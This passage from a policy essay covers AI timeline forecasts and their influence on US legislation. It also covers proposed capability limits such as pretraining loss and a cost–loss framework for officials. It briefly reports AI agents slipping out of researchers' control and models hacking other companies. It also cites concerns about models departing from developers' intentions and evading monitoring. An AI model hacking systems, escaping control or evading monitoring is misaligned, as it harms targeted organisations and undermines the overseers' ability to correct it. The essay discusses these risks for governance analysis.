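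Schiff (2026) shows how these influences can combine. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, he wrote that he had heard about an existential threat for years. He found two things new in September, that researchers were losing control of agents and that progress had exceeded even the companies' expectations. "It's science fiction come to life," he wrote. The earlier warnings had helped him understand these events, which in turn made the warnings believable. His colleagues on the SAFE AI Act gave similar reasons. Jacobs, quoted in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Sara Jacobs's office, 2026), complained that companies wrote their own rules while their models hacked other companies, and Beyer cited both recent incidents and a "growing chorus" of expert warnings.

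Politicians choose their public reasons for effect, so the content of their bills is better evidence than what they say. A hack is a reason for tighter security, audits and an off switch, but not for a limit on how fast capabilities may grow. That idea comes from the forecast that AI will speed up AI research until people lose control of it, which is also the basis of *AI 2027*. Incidents probably explain when Congress became interested, and forecasts explain some of what it proposed.

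Legislators did not adopt the forecasters' dates, though. Neither Schiff's post nor the announcement of the SAFE AI outline gives a year for AGI. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law on January 1, 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, but the *AI 2027* forecasters now expect AI to replace a company's best researchers in 2027. The bill's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately.

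### Agreeing on a limit, and on how to measure it

Companies have proposed their own limits. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards in September but said that pacing AI did not mean stopping it. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

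Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He has a point, because it sets no level at which anyone would have to stop, and a limit that companies can raise by their own judgement may never stop them. It would become a real limit if the companies published the thresholds in advance and let someone else decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

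The companies need a measure to set a threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability, p, to the word or fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Raising the probability to one in two would halve the perplexity. A lower loss means better prediction, so a limit would forbid companies to go below a set loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

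Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn tasks such as writing code. A company that had reached the limit could therefore stop improving its model's predictions and keep making it better at hacking or research without changing the official measure.

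In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These alternatives relate more directly to the danger that Kaplan and Pachocki both want to avoid, but outsiders can't check them without access to the company. Each company also knows roughly where it stands on each measure, so when companies argue about what to measure, they are partly arguing about who would have to stop first.

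### How much influence each group has had

All four groups have had officials' attention. They differ much more in what they got governments to adopt and how long it lasted.

| Group | What governments adopted | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Faster permits for data centres; a December 2025 order to challenge state AI laws in court | The Senate had already voted 99–1 against blocking state laws, and none of the December 2026 proposals overrides stronger ones |
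| Security officials | Chip export controls from 2022 | They survived a change of president, though Trump loosened them |
| Safety advocates | Biden's 2023 order on AI; laws in California, New York and Illinois | Trump repealed the order in 2025, but the testing office it led to survives as CAISI |
| Opponents citing missed dates | Light federal regulation in 2025 | By late 2026 the White House was in effect approving models before release |

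The export controls have lasted best, and AI timelines had the least to do with them. Safety advocates lost an executive order but kept an office, CAISI, with staff and expertise. The SAFE AI Act would now give it real power. Population agencies similarly outlasted the arguments for creating them, although there is a better case that CAISI is useful.

The Trump administration, which once dismissed the doomers, has also changed course without waiting for Congress. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A later president could withdraw that demand as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's order. A statute would be harder to undo, but any of the bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

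## How to state an AI forecast that officials can use

Officials have to decide whether to hire a team, pass a law or spend a large sum, and knowing when powerful AI will arrive isn't enough to make any of these decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and gain value only by influencing people's decisions.

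### Start from the decision

Weather forecasters use the cost–loss rule to work out when an uncertain danger justifies a precaution. Let C be the cost of the precaution, L the loss it would prevent if the danger came, and p the probability of the danger. The precaution saves pL on average, so it is worth taking when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI agents will shut down a country's payment system by the end of 2029, and the government is considering two measures.

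| Measure | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Probability that justifies it | Worth it at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team that tests new AI models and warns the banks | $200 million | $10 billion | Above 2% | Yes |
| New core software for every bank | $20 billion | $50 billion | Above 40% | No |

The team would cost $200 million and save $1 billion on average, and the software would cost $20 billion and save $5 billion. An official told only that such an attack was unlikely would probably reject both measures, and one told that it was coming might buy both.

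Palmer and Richardson found a similar problem in forecasts of rain in Europe in the summer of 2014, when they compared a single best prediction with probabilities drawn from many runs of the weather model. For people whose precautions were very cheap or very expensive compared with the loss they would prevent, the single prediction was no more useful than knowing how often it usually rains. The probabilities helped a much wider range of people.

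The rule can go wrong when the possible loss is enormous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), warns that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a catastrophe. L should include only the loss that the measure itself would prevent. If a testing team would avert one catastrophe in a thousand, its L is a thousandth of the total. If officials instead set L to the value of humanity's survival, C/L is close to zero and every measure passes. C also has to include harms that don't appear in a budget, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow and research that nobody starts. Officials have to estimate both C and L before they can use the rule.

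### Measures that are slow or permanent

The calculation changes if the testing team takes three years to recruit. If the government began recruiting in January 2027, the team would be ready in January 2030, too late to help with an attack by the end of 2029. The 10% chance of such an attack would then be no reason to create the team.

The case for the team would depend on later years. Suppose there is a further 6% chance of an attack during 2030. Delaying the decision by a year would leave 2030 uncovered, at an expected cost of $600 million (6% of $10 billion). That is three times the price of the team, so the government should start at once. Officials can work this out only if the forecast extends well past its headline year.

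An irreversible measure needs a higher probability to justify it. Suppose the chance of an attack rises to 45%, so that the new bank software is barely worth buying, because it costs $20 billion and saves an average of $22.5 billion. Suppose also that test results due in a year are equally likely to raise the chance to 80% or cut it to 10%. If the government waits, half the time it will spend $20 billion to save an average of $40 billion, and half the time it will spend nothing. Its average gain is $10 billion, compared with $2.5 billion if it buys the software now. This assumes that the attack can't happen during the wait, and waiting becomes less attractive as that risk grows.

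*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) advises companies buying AI to spend a little on a trial, learn from it, and keep the option of a full commitment. A government could similarly replace the software at one bank first.

Irreversible harm is a reason to act sooner. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, describe two ways to learn about a new technology. People can expand its use, which risks making something dangerous permanent, or hold off, which delays the benefits. A climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) shows that delaying action can be best when knowledge grows quickly and the danger slowly, and that early action is better when the reverse is true. With AI, both are growing quickly, so neither delay nor early action is right for every policy.

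### The parts of a usable forecast

A usable forecast first needs a milestone that people can recognise. Like the 2016 survey, the latest large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite has a wide gap between its median dates, 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A minister who took 2047 as the date for mass unemployment would be 69 years ahead of the same researchers' median for full automation.

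In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares a vague milestone to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can see that the cloud is there, but once they are in the mist, they can't agree on when they entered it. A precise milestone avoids that disagreement but may miss what matters. For example, the date when AI can do 99% of remote jobs may depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for people.

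Sarma and colleagues advise officials to choose a milestone that suits each decision. Security measures should respond to what a model can do, even if nobody outside the company can use it yet. Job programmes can wait until AI measurably affects employment, but the government has to build the capacity for retraining and benefits years beforehand.

The forecast also needs probabilities for several years. Ord took a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo had published before his November revision and divided it by American presidential term. It gave a 28% chance that AI would first match top experts at virtually everything during the current term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. This is more useful to a politician than a median of 2030 because it shows who would probably be in office at the time. Ord warns that ministers may treat such a wide range as permission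 to believe whichever date they prefer, like a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Officials will also ask whether anything they do would change the odds. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains why this is hard to answer. Forecasters might correctly think that a disaster is more likely if Congress passes a strict AI law, because a frightening incident would make both more likely. That doesn't mean the law would cause the disaster. Researchers are testing whether AI forecasters can tell correlation from causation by having them predict games of *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which anyone can reload an earlier position, change one thing and see what happens. Until there are results, officials should be wary of forecasts of what a policy will achieve.

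Forecasters should say beforehand what evidence would change their minds, though this is little help if nobody measures that evidence properly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* names such evidence in its title. It also criticizes Anthropic for not publishing the wording of the survey behind the 4x figure or how long people spent answering it.

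The review date should depend on how fast AI is changing. Sarma and colleagues think annual reviews will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, that length grows eightfold between annual reviews.

Finally, readers need to know the forecaster's interests and record. OpenAI paid for developing FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and answers, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Sarma and colleagues use the episode to argue for clearer disclosure. They also disclose that AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting for their own report. Readers may want to know this because the report discusses those companies' prospects.

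### A headline rewritten as a briefing

Here is how forecasters might rewrite Defense One's headline claim, that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", for an official deciding whether to pay for a team of model testers. The details are invented, and the milestone is narrower than superintelligence so that people can check whether a company has reached it.

> The government should fund the testing team this year. The team is worth its cost if there is more than a 5% chance that, by the end of 2028, there will be AI that a leading AI company would rather rely on than its best human researchers. The forecasters put the chance of such AI at 35% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028, 70% by the end of 2031 and 85% by the end of 2040. These figures do not apply to mass unemployment, which would probably come later if it came at all. If outside evaluators find by June 2027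 that AI can finish month-long research projects without help, the figure for 2028 will rise to about 65%. If they find that it can't, the figure will fall to about 35%. The forecasters will publish a revision on 1 July 2027 and every three months after that. One of them owns shares in an AI company, and two have campaigned for a pause. They expected too much progress in 2025 and too little in 2026.

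The two revised figures average 50%, as they should if the forecasters think both findings equally likely.

Some of this advice has better support than the rest.

| Advice | What it rests on | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Give probabilities | Experiments on warnings | The participants were students, and some relaxed too much when they saw a chance of about 20% |
| Name the decision | Historical cases: peak oil got hearings but no federal strategy, while population warnings came with a programme to fund | There are few cases, and each has other explanations |
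| Give several years | The headlines about *AI 2027* | This is a single case |
| Name the evidence and the review date | Tetlock's study, in which most experts changed their minds too little after a miss | Nobody has tested whether this keeps officials' trust |
| Disclose interests | Judgement, helped by the Chinese birth-planning agency's inflated figures | Readers may discount an honest forecast too heavily |

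### Thresholds in place of dates

A government can tie a policy to a measurement instead of a date. For example, it could require outside audits once AI can complete tasks of a certain length. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of slowing AI development, compares a ceiling on risk with a deadline when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. The ceiling extends the delay until the danger falls to a level society accepts, whereas a deadline ends the delay on schedule however much danger remains. The ceiling is more attractive if the aim is safety and somebody can measure the risk.

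The measures that governments and companies have proposed are not very good. Biden's 2023 order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer operations than that, in many cases far fewer. That threshold would have missed most of these models, including some that had advanced the state of the art.

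Pretraining loss, the measure that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, does not reliably track a model's overall ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. These comparisons come from Kaplan, who also thinks companies could easily cheat by training a model in a way that made its loss look worse without making the model weaker (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026).

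Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions, so a bad threshold could increase the danger it was meant to control. He would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks pretraining loss could still be an improvement on counting operations, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

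Even a good measure is of little use to officials if the results arrive late. Anthropic's figures include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the company's best public model, and a regulator who tested models only on release would not have known about it.

Forecasters can set the threshold low enough to allow for the delay. Suppose a government wants a safeguard in place before AI can carry out a hacking project that would take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. If the length of the projects AI can carry out doubles every four months, officials learn about new models four months late, and they need eight months to respond, that length will double three times before the safeguard is ready. The threshold should therefore be an eighth of a month, or about 21 working hours.

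If the safeguard takes three years to build, there will be ten doublings in that time, so the threshold falls to about ten minutes, a level AI passed long ago. A government can therefore use thresholds to trigger measures it can take quickly, but it has to start slower measures based on a forecast.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials reconsider a policy when AI crosses certain thresholds, such as automating more than half of AI research, but they caution against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were expected to last for years, but none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues conclude that officials can't know in advance what crossing a threshold will mean or which response will suit it.

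That is a good reason not to make an expensive or permanent measure automatic. But if crossing a threshold leads only to a discussion, officials can ignore the threshold, as they ignored the earlier milestones. A reasonable compromise is to make cheap, reversible steps such as an outside test within thirty days automatic, and leave expensive or permanent ones to a vote. This is a judgement, since no government has run such a system for AI long enough to show whether it works.

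### How much weight short timelines deserve

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between three and a hundred years from now. He argues for planning for the whole range. By 2035, for instance, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response to American export controls, so a policy that helps if AI comes in 2028 could backfire if it comes later. He also defends slow projects such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he thinks there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive first, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

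Critics accept the wide range but think most people working on AI safety should concentrate on its early end. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, the near future is easier to plan for, and an early arrival would be more dangerous because the world would be less prepared. They also expect work that assumes AI will come soon to remain useful if it comes later.

Suppose short timelines have a 25% chance, and each kind of work helps only in the case it was meant for. Work aimed at short timelines is then the better choice if it would do more than three times as much good in its case as work aimed at long timelines would do in its own. At Ord's 20%, it would have to do more than four times as much. So the two sides could agree on the dates and still disagree about what to do, because they differ over how much more a person can achieve when time is short, which nobody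 has measured.

The history of population policy partly supports Ord, because the institutions that foundations began building in the 1950s lasted for decades. But according to the latest forecasts, AI safety groups may not have the decades that those foundations had.

The dispute matters less to governments, because Ord agrees that they should prepare more for an early arrival. He complains that specialists may already be betting too heavily on it. A ministry can pay for both a testing team this year and a ten-year research programme.

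### Whether to bet on one future

Leicht wants policy organisations to take much bigger risks. He thinks each should choose one path AI might take and plan its alliances, hiring and proposals around it. A group that expects mass job losses, for example, would ally with unions now. If AI took a different path, the group might become nearly obsolete. Leicht accepts this because other groups would have bet on other paths, so the field as a whole would be prepared.

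Sarma and colleagues prefer measures that are useful no matter when AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test models. The British government has taken a similar approach in GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures that officials can use to test a policy. According to Brookings (2020), planners who have only one scenario are more likely to cling to their first estimate of a risk.

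Leicht's advice makes sense for a small advocacy group among many, but only if the groups choose different futures. If they share funders and friends, they will probably choose the same one, a danger he recognises. His advice does not suit a ministry, because a country has only one and citizens can't switch to another if it guesses wrong. China's leaders committed to one view of the country's future population, and women suffered under the resulting one-child policy for 35 years.

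### Whether a vivid date wins attention

*AI 2027* reached the vice president, who probably would not have discussed a table of probabilities with a newspaper columnist. Fukuyama's title attracted far more readers than his argument alone could have. But the Hirsch report on peak oil named no date and stressed the uncertainty, and House members still discussed it for an hour on the floor. Neither it nor the dated forecasts of peak oil led officials to adopt a strategy. These cases suggest that a vivid date helps a forecast win attention, but they give little reason to think it helps with adoption.

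A vivid story has drawbacks as a forecast. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, admits that a scenario can't easily show which parts its writers are sure of, because nobody writes a story in which the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability". Writing out a future in detail also makes it seem more likely, and a busy official may not have time to read the scenario.

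The date also causes trouble because, according to Ord, most people take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He expects this to happen to *AI 2027*, and fears that people will dismiss the wider AI safety community along with it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone that a year or two was left and then not acting as though he believed it. Kokotajlo replied that he had always given a spread of probabilities. He felt he was in a double bind, since other people accused him of panicking.

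Forecasting a date for an event can even help bring it forward. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that manufacturers tried to keep. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A company or government that sees a famous forecast of AGI in 2027 could likewise decide that it has to build AGI by then.

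Scenarios are more clearly useful for testing a policy than for predicting a date. While writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause, the AI Futures Project noticed that neither country could check that the other had stopped. The group added an earlier crash programme to develop the technology for checking, which changed what it wanted governments to do first. This benefit doesn't depend on the year the story is set in.

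Forecasters could therefore publish the story under a title without a year and give officials a briefing with the probabilities. They might lose some readers, but nobody knows how many. Researchers could test the two formats by sending some legislators' offices a story with a specific year and others a one-page summary with a range of years, then asking staff six months later what they remembered and whether they had acted on it.
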